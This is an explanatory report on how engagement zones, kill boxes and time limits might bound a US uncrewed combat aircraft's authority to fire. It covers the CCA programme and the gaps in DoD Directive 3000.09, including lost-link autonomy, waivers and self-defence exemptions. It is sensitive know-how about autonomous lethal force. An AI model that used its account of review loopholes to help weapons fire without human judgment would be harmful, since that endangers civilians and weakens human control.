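# Engagement zones, kill boxes and time limits as bounds on an uncrewed aircraft's authority to fire

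## What are these zones and time limits, and why might they be applied to uncrewed combat aircraft?

An engagement zone is a block of airspace in which a commander has decided in advance who is responsible for shooting down hostile aircraft. Fighters normally do this in a fighter engagement zone, and surface-to-air missiles do it in a missile engagement zone. A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. These measures have start and end times as well as boundaries. Armed forces devised them for human pilots and missile crews, who often cannot talk to one another when they need to. The US Air Force has now ordered uncrewed jets that carry air-to-air missiles, and the same measures could in principle also define where and for how long such an aircraft may fire without asking a person about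 each target.

### Keeping order in a crowded sky

Fighters, helicopters, drones and transport aircraft share the air over a battlefield with artillery shells and missiles, and often with airliners and relief flights uninvolved in the war. Collisions are one danger, but *Joint Airspace Control* (2014), a US doctrine manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, focuses throughout on the danger that somebody shoots at a friendly, neutral or civil aircraft by mistake. An officer called the airspace control authority, who is normally also the commander of the joint air forces, is responsible for preventing this without grounding everyone.

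Controllers manage aircraft in two ways. Under positive control, a controller follows each aircraft on radar or another sensor, knows whose it is, and can direct it by voice or data link. The controller may sit in a ground station or in a radar aircraft such as the E-3 AWACS. Under procedural control, no one needs to track the aircraft. Pilots follow rules that everyone received beforehand, such as flying in a set corridor, staying below a certain altitude, or keeping out of an area between certain hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe procedural control as activating airspace "by defined volume and time", and a bounded authority to fire could be described in almost the same words.

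Positive control lowers the risk further, but it needs more radars, radios and people, as well as continuous communication with every aircraft under control. Commanders therefore combine it with procedural control. US doctrine requires any positive control scheme to include a way of falling back on procedural control when the radars or radios fail, so the published zones and corridors also serve as a backup.

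In practice the two methods overlap. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), a manual from the centre that writes shared procedures for the US services, describes what happens when an aircraft arrives in a controlled area. The controller confirms its identity and checks that its reported position matches the controller's own picture to within three nautical miles. Flying in accordance with the airspace control order is one accepted sign that an aircraft is friendly, along with coded electronic replies and data link reports. Uncrewed aircraft go through the same check-in by text chat.

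### From request to published order

The rules are distributed in two documents. The air tasking order assigns aircraft to missions. The airspace control order, which may be issued as part of the air tasking order or separately, lists the airspace control measures in force. These measures are defined volumes of airspace with rules for their use, and the order gives their positions, altitudes and times. Both documents draw on the airspace control plan, which sets standing procedures for the whole operation and changes less often. The joint force commander approves the plan.

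A unit requests a measure, such as a zone or corridor, and the airspace control authority approves, amends or refuses it. If the authority and another senior commander cannot agree, the joint force commander decides. Staff then fit the approved measures together and publish them. An air tasking order usually covers 24 hours of flying, but planners start work on it long before the first take-off. The full cycle customarily lasts about 72 hours, though this varies by theatre, so planners work on several days' orders at once.

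Changes can go out faster than that, because staff publish amendments during the day and controllers pass them on by voice or data link, both at check-in and afterwards. In a notional example, a squadron asks on Monday for a zone that opens at noon on Wednesday, and the order containing it goes out on Tuesday evening. At one o'clock on Wednesday, a relief flight needs to cross the zone. The staff close part of it, and every aircraft in radio contact learns of the change within minutes. An aircraft that has lost its link still follows Tuesday evening's order, in which the whole zone is open.

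Neither order gives permission to shoot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expressly deny the airspace control authority any power to approve or forbid combat operations. ALSSA lists the sources of authority to engage as the area air defence plan, the rules of engagement and the special instructions that accompany the daily orders. A zone determines who is responsible for engaging, but the pilot, missile crew or controller with that authority must still judge whether a particular radar contact is hostile. Using a zone to limit an uncrewed aircraft's fire would therefore go beyond what the zone's designers had in mind, because no crew would be aboard to make that judgment.

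### The collaborative combat aircraft

The collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) makes the question practical. It is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force intends to arm and use in combat alongside crewed fighters. Two companies have built prototypes, General Atomics with the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril with the YFQ-44A. The General Atomics jet can carry missiles in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature small, while Anduril's carries them only under its wings (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

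Each aircraft runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps it in the air and handles take-off, landing and the planned route, while mission autonomy chooses its tactical actions. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the Air Force named RTX Collins Aerospace, which makes Sidekick, and Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, as the two suppliers of mission autonomy then working on the prototypes. That month, Sidekick controlled the YFQ-42A in flight for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent commands. Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February. Shield AI advertises that its software can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones without human help, but limiting where an aircraft may fire is a different and harder problem than limiting where it flies.

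Neither product is tied to one airframe. Every supplier must comply with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common standard that the Air Force owns, so that the service can move software between aircraft and replace it without redesigning the jet.

According to FlightGlobal (2026), the first version of the software has a narrow remit of air-to-air weapons employment and communication with crewed aircraft, which includes taking instructions from their pilots and sending back sensor data. Weapons testing followed the same air-to-air line:

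- In February the YFQ-44A began flying with inert missile bodies.
- In July the Air Force announced that it had fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to the Air Force spokesperson cited in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).
- In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. The pilot gave broad tactical instructions, and the software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, as ExecutiveGov described in *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026).
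- In November the YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120, from the internal bay and again at a digital target.

These tests show that the aircraft can carry and release a missile and that a pilot can direct one from another cockpit. They show little about how well the software would tell a hostile aircraft from a neutral one, since a digital target has no real identity for the software to get wrong.

In June 2026, while testing was still under way, the Air Force chose both aircraft for production and dropped the prototype's "Y" from their names, making them the FQ-42 and FQ-44. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of buying more than 150 by the end of the decade, against a long-term goal of about 1,000. Later plans call for 500 by 2032. The same announcement widened the software competition. Six companies are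 now in a six-year pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, from which the Air Force expects to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. It may still license software from any of the six during that period, so the software that chooses a jet's tactics could change more than once in the jet's life.

By early December 2026 production had started, but its funding was not fully settled. The Air Force received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September (Singsit, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*, 2026). General Atomics, in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), described production as well under way but funded by the company while the government's funding plans "mature". The Air Force has not disclosed the value of the contracts or how many aircraft each company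 will build, according to Military Times in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

### Who approves the shot

A person can authorise an uncrewed aircraft's shot in three broad ways. In the simplest, the aircraft finds a target and fires only if someone approves that particular attack. Under supervision, the software proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With delegated authority to fire, a person approves a bounded set of attacks in advance, for instance on any aircraft of a certain type inside a certain zone before a certain time, and the aircraft may then attack targets that nobody has individually approved. Specialists often call these arrangements a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The last label is slightly misleading, since a person has still decided in advance which class of targets the aircraft may attack.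 Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not prescribe any one of the three.

Jamming is the clearest reason to expect pressure towards delegation. Shot-by-shot approval, like positive control, needs a working link at the moment of decision. Losing the link prevents the shot, which protects bystanders but also lets an enemy stop the aircraft from firing by jamming the link. Whether supervision has the same weakness depends on what the aircraft does when it loses contact with its supervisor. If it must hold fire, supervision needs the link as much as shot-by-shot approval does. If it may carry on, it is exercising delegated authority, possibly without anyone having stated the limits. Delegation needs the link only beforehand, when the person sets the bounds, much as procedural control needs it only when the order goes out.

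High closing speeds also leave little time to ask a pilot for permission to fire. In a notional head-on encounter, two aircraft each flying at 600 knots close at 1,200 knots, or 20 nautical miles a minute, so from 40 miles apart they meet in two minutes. If the request, the pilot's look at the screen and the reply take 30 seconds in total, the aircraft are 10 miles closer when the answer arrives. If the pilot, who is also flying a fighter, directs four CCAs with two possible targets each and handles requests one at a time at 15 seconds each, the eighth answer arrives after two minutes, just as the aircraft meet.

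This arithmetic does not make delegation necessary. A pilot might approve several targets with one decision, or send the CCAs ahead early enough to leave time for questions. Aircraft flying close together may be able to keep a short-range link that is hard to jam. A commander can also accept losing some shots so that a person can look at each target. There is little public evidence on pilot workload, since the October flight paired one pilot with one CCA.

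For now, the Air Force rejects delegation, at least publicly. In its account of the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the service states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator, who keeps command and control at all times, decides whether to release a weapon. Delegated authority to fire is therefore a possibility for these aircraft, not current Air Force practice. The Air Force could revise this policy under a later chief of staff or during a war, without changing the software much.

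In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical weapons programmes, said more loosely that the tests confirm a CCA can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The natural reading, given the rest of the announcement, is that a person decides to attack and the software then does the mechanical work, such as manoeuvring into range, passing target data to the missile and releasing it. But "parameters" could also mean conditions under which the aircraft may go ahead, in which case the pilot would be defining something close to a bounded authority. White did not say what the parameters are, or whether they include a place and a time.

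## What does each kind of zone permit?

Most of these measures permit less than their names suggest. Neither an engagement zone nor a kill box makes everything inside it a target.

The airspace control order lists the measures together, but different commanders are responsible for them. Engagement zones fall under the area air defence commander, who defends the force against enemy aircraft and missiles. The airspace control authority approves the measures that organise traffic, such as restricted operations zones. Land and amphibious commanders set up most fire support coordination measures, the lines and areas on the ground that permit or restrict attacks on surface targets.

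The Joint Chiefs of Staff also class air defence measures, which include every engagement zone, as restrictive, and the kill box as permissive. A planner who treated a fighter engagement zone as permission for a CCA to fire would therefore be relying on a measure that US doctrine counts as a limit.

### Fighter engagement zones

US doctrine and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) define a fighter engagement zone in the same words, as one where responsibility for engaging air threats "normally rests with fighter aircraft". Commanders choose one where fighters have a clear advantage over ground-based weapons, such as greater range, and usually place it higher and farther out than short-range ground defences can reach.

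The US entry's only rule about firing applies to the missile crews. Inside the zone, they may fire only in self-defense or at a target that they have positively identified as hostile and that a higher authority has assigned to them. The entry does not exempt fighter pilots from identifying what they shoot at.

In a notional example, a fighter engagement zone is open from noon until four o'clock. At one o'clock it contains three aircraft that do not answer radio calls: an enemy bomber, an airliner that has strayed off its route, and a friendly fighter whose radio and transponder have failed. All three are inside the zone while it is open, so a fighter pilot still has to identify each one, check that the rules of engagement allow an attack on the bomber, and make sure nobody friendly is in the missile's way. The main tool for identification is electronic interrogation, a coded radio query that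 friendly military aircraft answer automatically. None of these three aircraft would give the military reply. NATO warns crews not to rely on interrogation alone and wants at least one other source to agree.

US planners also treat the authority to attack as separate from the zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) covers coordination measures under airspace control, and commit and engagement authorities under identification. Commit authority is the power to send fighters towards a contact, and engagement authority is the power to order or allow an attack on it. A commander could keep engagement authority at headquarters one day and pass it down to flight leaders the next without moving the zone's boundary.

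A CCA with air-to-air missiles would most naturally fly in a fighter engagement zone, but the zone would determine only where the aircraft operated. Software, or a person at the other end of a data link, would have to identify targets and make the other checks.

### Missile engagement zones

NATO describes missile engagement zones in slightly stronger terms than the US does, as airspace normally reserved for engagements by surface-to-air missiles. Commanders use these zones to protect important sites, forward troops and rear areas. Missiles work in any weather, and long-range ones can break up a massed raid before fighters have to engage.

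US doctrine divides missile engagement zones by the reach of the weapons. High-altitude zones are assigned to high-altitude surface-to-air missiles (the 2014 manual misprints them as "surface-to-surface"), and low-altitude zones to low-to-medium-altitude ones. A zone for short-range weapons can sit inside either. Debris from a ballistic missile intercepted in a high-altitude zone falls through the airspace below, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want planners to have procedures for clearing aircraft out quickly. Central control may not be possible in a short-range zone, which leaves each crew to decide more for itself.

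Missile crews still have to identify their targets, and a CCA makes this harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that uncrewed aircraft do not always give a clear radar or electronic signature, and that defenders must be able to tell friendly ones from enemy drones and cruise missiles. A CCA that strays out of a fighter zone into a missile zone is therefore in some danger of being shot down by its own side.

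Naval doctrine sometimes lets human pilots cross a boundary to finish an attack. NATO describes a crossover zone beyond the ships' missile engagement zone, which a fighter in hot pursuit may enter to complete an interception. The fighter has to give the ships a countdown of the seconds left until it can engage. A CCA that had lost its link could not do this and would have to break off at the boundary.

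### Joint engagement zones

Fighters and surface-to-air missiles may engage at the same time in a joint engagement zone. Commanders like this because an attacker has to defend against two quite different weapons at once. They can still divide the targets, for example by assigning enemy aircraft to the fighters and incoming missiles to the ground batteries.

A joint engagement zone requires a higher standard of identification than separate fighter and missile zones. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, its success depends on telling friendly, neutral and enemy aircraft apart. Under positive control, controllers can do much of this from a shared radar picture and assign targets as they appear. Under procedural control, every air defence system in the zone must be able to do it. If that condition cannot be met, the doctrine calls for separate zones instead.

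A commander could properly let a CCA fight in a joint zone while out of contact with its controllers only if its software could distinguish enemy from neutral aircraft by itself, which is a demanding requirement.

### Weapons free zones

One air defence measure, the weapons free zone, does let location partly substitute for identification. Crews may fire at any target there that is "not positively recognized as friendly", whereas elsewhere they normally need evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The area air defence commander declares the weapons free status, and the airspace control authority establishes the zone. Commanders use these zones to protect key sites other than air bases, and in areas where command and control is limited. NATO describes the zones as protection by surface-based weapons, which do not include fighters.

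A weapons free zone would be a dangerous limit on an uncrewed aircraft's fire, although software could easily apply its rule. The rule permits fire at anything not identified as friendly, which could include an airliner or a friendly fighter with a dead transponder. Planners can keep such traffic away from a small fixed site, and US doctrine advises them to route low-level friendly flights around weapons free zones. Over an area large enough for fighters to patrol, they would have to keep out every aircraft that might fail to identify itself.

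### Restricted operations zones and no-fire areas

A restricted operations zone is airspace that the airspace control authority reserves for a particular activity, such as refuelling, a parachute drop or a fighter patrol, while restricting other users. It does not give the occupants permission to fire, and it does not designate intruders as hostile. An aircraft that strays into a refuelling track has broken an airspace rule, which is weak evidence that it is hostile.

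US doctrine includes a zone for uncrewed aircraft, called an unmanned aircraft area, which generally covers the place where the aircraft does its work but not the route there. It is meant to keep the aircraft and other traffic apart. Other orders set what the aircraft may attack.

Coordination measures apply to weapons in flight as well as aircraft, and NATO warns that unannounced transit by either may result in friendly fire. In a notional example, a CCA in a fighter engagement zone detects a hostile aircraft 30 miles away, and a tanker is refuelling fighters in a restricted operations zone halfway between them. Fighters are responsible for that target, but the missile would fly through the tanker's airspace. Either someone clears the shot with the refuelling zone's controllers, or the CCA must move and fire from elsewhere.

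A no-fire area is the strictest prohibition among these measures. In US doctrine, a unit of any size may set one up. Friendly forces may not deliver fires or their effects into it, so a bomb that lands outside the boundary but throws fragments across it breaks the rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area may approve fires there mission by mission, and a commander whose force is attacked by an enemy inside the area may fire back with the minimum force required if immediate protection is needed. NATO's airspace doctrine does not list the no-fire area and refers to a separate fire support publication for the full set of measures.

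A no-fire area's prohibition would be much easier to write into software than its self-defence exception, which depends on a commander's judgment of urgency and of how much force is enough. A cautious designer could leave the exception out because a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has no crew to protect, but the aircraft then could not fire into the area to help troops on the ground. Outside the area, an attacker needs the same authority as before.

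### What a kill box removes

Aircraft can attack in a kill box without coordinating with the headquarters that set it up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also let them attack there without terminal attack control, in which a trained controller, often on the ground with the troops, directs each attack and clears the aircraft to release its weapons.

The official texts leave some doubt about whether setting up a kill box also grants authority to engage. The US manual gives a kill box's primary purpose as "to allow lethal attack against surface targets", which on its own sounds like a grant of authority, but the rest of the sentence names two forms of coordination that the attacker can do without. NATO's definition, which comes closest to settling the question, refers to rapid attacks "within the bounds of law of armed conflict and rules of engagement". This wording implies that the authority to attack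 comes from elsewhere and the kill box makes it quicker to use.

NATO does not explicitly state that a kill box confers no authority, and a particular theatre's rules of engagement could tie permission to fire to an open box. Even then, neither definition treats an object as hostile because of its location. An aircrew that finds a line of trucks in a kill box still has to establish that the trucks are military, that the rules of engagement allow an attack on them and that the likely harm to civilians is not excessive. The same reading fits the free-fire area, despite its name. Its definition only lets weapons fire into the area without additional coordination with the headquarters that set it up.

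Commanders can drop the controller's clearance in a kill box because the aircrew still looks at each target. If an uncrewed aircraft flew in the same box with nobody approving its shots, no person would be looking at the individual target. The kill box is the closest thing in current doctrine to delegated authority to fire, but its designers assumed there would be a pilot, whom delegation would remove.

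### Blue and purple

US forces have used two types of kill box. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) explains that a blue kill box permits air-to-surface fires. Artillery fire stays out of it, so pilots do not have to worry about shells at their altitude.

A purple kill box lets aircraft attack surface targets, and lets artillery and rockets deliver indirect fire (at targets the gunners cannot see), without further coordination. The commander therefore has to keep the aircraft and shells apart in advance, usually by restricting the aircraft's altitude and setting a maximum height for the shells. As a notional example, aircraft might stay above 15,000 feet and shells below 12,000. The commander gains firepower, but pilots may not be able to descend for a better look at a target.

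### From map grid to fire support measure

The kill box began mainly as a way to divide up the map so that aircraft stayed apart. Neuenswander and his co-authors, writing for the US services' doctrine centre, trace it to the 1991 Gulf War, when the air component laid a grid over the battlefield with cells about 30 nautical miles long and slightly narrower. It used the cells beyond the fire support coordination line, short of which the land commander controls all attacks on surface targets. Air Force pilots known as killer scouts passed on targets within a cell and kept the attacking aircraft out of each other's way. Because the theatre had no common reference system, controllers also used the cells to direct aircraft from one place to another.

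The same grid served in Kosovo and in the first operations in Afghanistan. In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the air component of US Central Command wrote new procedures that labelled every cell in the theatre a kill box and divided each one into nine squares of 10 by 10 nautical miles. Because the label now covered the whole theatre, it did not by itself authorize anyone to attack. Aircraft carried out interdiction, meaning attacks on enemy ground forces beyond the immediate battle, only in "open" boxes, where land forces kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude. A box that was not open could be used for any other activity, and controllers might send a pilot to one to refuel.

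Reviews after the invasion recommended separating the two uses. In June 2005 the services issued a joint manual that for the first time made the kill box a fire support coordination measure. Component commanders were to set up and adjust kill boxes in consultation with the other commanders affected. The manual introduced the blue and purple types. It also moved the map grid into a separate reference system, so that a pilot going to refuel would go to a "cell" and aircraft would go to a kill box only for interdiction.

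A joint test programme soon developed a rival concept, the "joint fires area", which kept about 85 per cent of the 2005 manual's content but dropped the colours and depended on planning software not due until 2009. In May 2008 the group revising the manual adopted the concept's best practices but kept the kill box name and the two colours, and declined to build the procedures around untested software. US forces in Korea used stacked areas in which each colour stood for an altitude layer. This account comes from the ALSA Center's *Air Land Sea Bulletin* (2008), whose publishers caution that its articles are not official positions.

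The services planned to issue the revised manual early in 2009. By 2014 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the kill box as a permissive fire support coordination measure with an associated airspace measure, and in April 2019 they reissued their main manual on the subject, *Joint Fire Support*. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022) contains the current shared procedures. Its distribution is restricted, so it is hard to tell from public documents whether the colours still mean what they did in 2005.

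NATO's 2024 definition still begins with the older meaning of a kill box, a three-dimensional reference system. It also treats the box as a permissive measure for dynamic targeting, which means attacks on targets that turn up too late for the planned schedule. Anyone who loaded kill boxes into an aircraft's software would therefore have to record whether each one only labelled an area on the map or opened it to attack.

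### Why the kill box does not fit an air-to-air CCA

The kill box has the language closest to delegated authority, but it removes coordination requirements only for attacks on surface targets. The first CCA software is for air-to-air combat, so an open kill box would not help a CCA pursuing an enemy fighter through the box's airspace. The fighter engagement zone does cover air targets, but it only assigns a responsibility and has no wording about attacking without further coordination or without a controller. The kill box will become directly relevant if the Air Force later gives the aircraft air-to-ground weapons.

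It is hard to apply a kill box's wording to an air-to-air zone with a fighter zone's dimensions, because a commander's knowledge of what is inside goes out of date much faster in the air than on land. The land commander who agrees to a kill box knows roughly where friendly troops are, and they move slowly. A column of trucks driving at 15 knots would take two hours to cross a box 30 nautical miles wide, while an airliner at 480 knots would cross a fighter zone 40 nautical miles wide in five minutes. A commander might reasonably expect a kill box to stay clear of friendly troops for an afternoon, but could not expect the same of airspace without controlling everything that enters it. A ground commander can also account for the friendly forces near a kill box, whereas aircraft in a fighter zone may belong to several services, several countries or an airline.

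NATO doctrine expressly allows the airspace control authority to specify other areas and their uses when the listed measures do not meet operational needs. Under US doctrine, that authority cannot approve combat operations, so the area air defence commander would have to decide separately, under the rules of engagement, which aircraft an armed uncrewed aircraft may attack in such a zone. The weapons free zone is a precedent for pairing the two decisions, but its test for identifying targets would be far too loose for airspace that neutral aircraft might enter.

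The table compares what the measures mean for a crew or machine that is about to fire. Under every measure, the shooter also has to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

| Measure | Target type | Effect | What the shooter must still establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter engagement zone | Air | Gives fighters normal responsibility; limits fire by missile crews | That the target is hostile, that the shooter has engagement authority and that the missile's path is clear |
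| Missile engagement zone (high- or low-altitude) | Air | Gives surface-to-air missiles normal responsibility | That the target is hostile and not a friendly aircraft in transit |
| Joint engagement zone | Air | Lets fighters and missiles engage at the same time | Whether each aircraft is friendly, neutral or enemy, and which weapon should take the target |
| Weapons free zone | Air | Lets crews fire at anything not positively recognised as friendly | That nothing identifies the target as friendly |
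| Restricted operations zone | None | Reserves airspace for one activity and restricts other users | Everything; a shot through the zone also needs coordination with its controllers |
| Blue kill box | Surface | Removes further coordination and terminal attack control for air-to-surface fires | That the target is a lawful military one and that no friendly forces or civilians are at undue risk |
| Purple kill box | Surface | Does the same while artillery and rockets fire into the same area | The same, and that the aircraft is keeping to its altitude limits |
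| No-fire area | Surface | Prohibits fires and their effects | That the weapon's effects will stay outside, or that an exception applies |

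## What limits of place and time do US policy and international rules require?

Zones and kill boxes bind the people taking part in one operation, while other rules cover weapons in every operation and bind the officials who design and buy them as well as the commanders who use them. US policy requires weapons with autonomous functions to finish their attacks within limits of place and time, but it lets commanders decide how large the area is and how long the attack may last. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding one.

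### The rule in Directive 3000.09

The main US text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without people aboard, but excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and unarmed aircraft. It applies to design as well as use, so it covers a missile-armed CCA from the design stage.

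Weapons must "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and must respect other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

In a hypothetical example, a commander lets a CCA attack an enemy bomber west of a river until three o'clock. At two minutes to three the bomber turns east, and the CCA cannot get into a firing position before the bomber crosses the river. The CCA may break off, or it may request an extension from its operator, who can grant or refuse it.

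The directive does not define "engagement", so it is not entirely clear what the limits apply to. A CCA might patrol for four hours with permission to attack anything that fits a description, and each attack might take two minutes. If an engagement is a single attack, the rule limits those two minutes but hardly limits the patrol. If it is the whole task that the commander set, the patrol must also match the commander's intentions. The wider reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a commander who delegates authority to fire forms intentions about the patrol and may not yet know anything about the individual attacks. As long as a person approves every shot, the difference hardly matters, because the operator decides when each engagement begins.

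### Whether the rule forbids unbounded weapons

The earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), set a limit on time but not on place. Weapons had to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions or, if they could not, stop or seek human input. A weapon that attacked on schedule but 40 miles from the expected place would have met this requirement, though it might have violated the directive's general requirement to minimise unintended engagements.

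Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition and is now an executive at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his commentary on the new wording, Scharre (2023) concluded that the department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography".

This is right, but the text sets no maximum area or duration. For example, one notional authority for a CCA might cover a square 20 nautical miles on each side for 30 minutes, and another for the same aircraft might cover a square 500 nautical miles on each side for 12 hours. The second covers 625 times the area for 24 times as long, yet both satisfy the rule if the commander intended them. The rule excludes weapons that cannot keep to the limits their commander sets. This is useful because engineers must build in some way of keeping within a boundary,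 but the rule does not require the boundary to be small.

Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior reviewers verify that its design can keep engagements within the intended time and area. The checks required before the weapon reaches operational units do not repeat this one. At the design stage nobody knows which war the aircraft will fly in, so reviewers can establish that it will obey a boundary but cannot judge whether a particular boundary is sensible.

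Scharre's "cannot" is also a little strong for a reason he points out himself. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons met the standard, but since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons meet it. The new glossary also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission.

Limits on the size of a zone therefore have to come from elsewhere. Both editions require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though neither defines "appropriate" with a number. A commander who authorised attacks across a whole theatre for a day would still struggle to show that anyone had exercised much judgment over each one. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply throughout, and in practice they would probably constrain a commander sooner than the directive's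 wording on place and time.

### What each edition provides for lost link

In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule would have allowed a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) sent after a particular enemy fighter to continue its attack after jamming began, but not to switch to another fighter.

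The 2023 edition has no such clause, but its definitions preserve part of the clause's effect. They define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A CCA designed to start choosing its own targets when the link failed would therefore have an autonomous mode and need senior approval. The glossary also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and the Department of Defense requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

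Neither edition requires an approved autonomous weapon to hold fire simply because it has lost its link, since the 2012 clause on lost links covered only semi-autonomous weapons. The rule on place and time still applies. Without a link the aircraft cannot get further input, so it must end any engagement that it cannot finish inside its limits. Within those limits, it may keep attacking as before. A CCA with a 12-hour authority over a wide area could therefore attack for many hours with nobody able to intervene.

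### Which attacks count as autonomous

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Weapons that a person watches and can stop also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

The 2023 edition explains for the first time what a specific target group is. It can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a particular model of aircraft. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive, because people had argued for years about how much choice a weapon could have and still count as semi-autonomous. If a pilot selects a flight of four enemy fighters and the CCA decides which one to attack first, the CCA is semi-autonomous. If a commander permits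 it to attack any bomber of one model inside a zone until four o'clock, it is autonomous, even if the commander drew the zone carefully.

In one case, the directive lets a tight limit of place and time keep a weapon semi-autonomous. Homing missiles that find their target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The small search area is meant to keep the missile on targets the operator has already picked, whereas a commander who draws a zone before the enemy has taken off has not picked any targets.

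The Air Force says publicly that only a human operator decides whether a CCA releases a weapon, which would make the aircraft semi-autonomous. The directive would then require no senior review, provided that the Air Force does not intend the aircraft to function autonomously in any mode. Scharre, citing the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems as examples, takes this condition to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review. If so, the Air Force could not give the software a wartime option to fire without an operator's decision and still treat the aircraft as semi-autonomous until that option was used.

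### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The officials check the limits of place and time, how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, whether it leaves room for human judgment, and what lawyers have concluded about it. Before fielding, they also want proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

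An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This could matter a good deal for CCAs, because the Air Force expects to be able to change suppliers of mission autonomy software during a jet's life, and a new supplier brings new algorithms. Adding air-to-ground weapons would also change the targets. Somebody would have to decide each time whether the difference was substantial, and the directive gives no measure for that.

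Commanders cannot avoid the review by publishing a zone. The Department of Defense makes combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If a CCA were approved only to attack targets a pilot had selected, a commander who told it to attack anything hostile in a fighter engagement zone would violate the directive, even if the airspace control order listed the zone correctly.

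The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, all three reviewing officials had to request the waiver, and it could not cover the legal review. Scharre reads the change from "and" to "or" as allowing any one of them to request it now. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct one. Under a waiver, the rule on place and time would still apply, but no senior official would have to verify that the aircraft could follow it.

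### The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles

Some CCA shots could be exempt from senior review. The Department of Defense does not require that review for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Materiel means equipment, not people, and Scharre counts aircraft as materiel, so an enemy fighter would qualify even though its pilot might die. A CCA is an autonomous vehicle, and the text does not rule out a CCA firing to defend itself.

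A narrower exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms. It applies only to local defence against time-critical attacks, which leave little time to react, or saturation attacks, which are meant to overwhelm the defence with numbers. Scharre noticed that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles lacks this condition. The directive's flow chart shows the same difference, so it is probably not just a drafting slip. Read literally, the directive gives a CCA more freedom to defend itself than to defend an F-22 flying beside it.

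The table applies both exemptions to notional shots that a CCA chooses for itself while an operator supervises.

| Target of the shot | Does an exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| A missile flying towards the CCA | Yes, as defence of an uncrewed vehicle |
| An enemy fighter that has just fired at another CCA | Yes, on the same ground |
| An enemy fighter 40 miles away, heading towards the CCAs, that has not fired | Arguable, because the text contains no test of distance or urgency |
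| An enemy fighter closing on the F-22 that the CCA accompanies | Only as local defence against a time-critical or saturation attack |
| An enemy transport aircraft that threatens nobody nearby | No |

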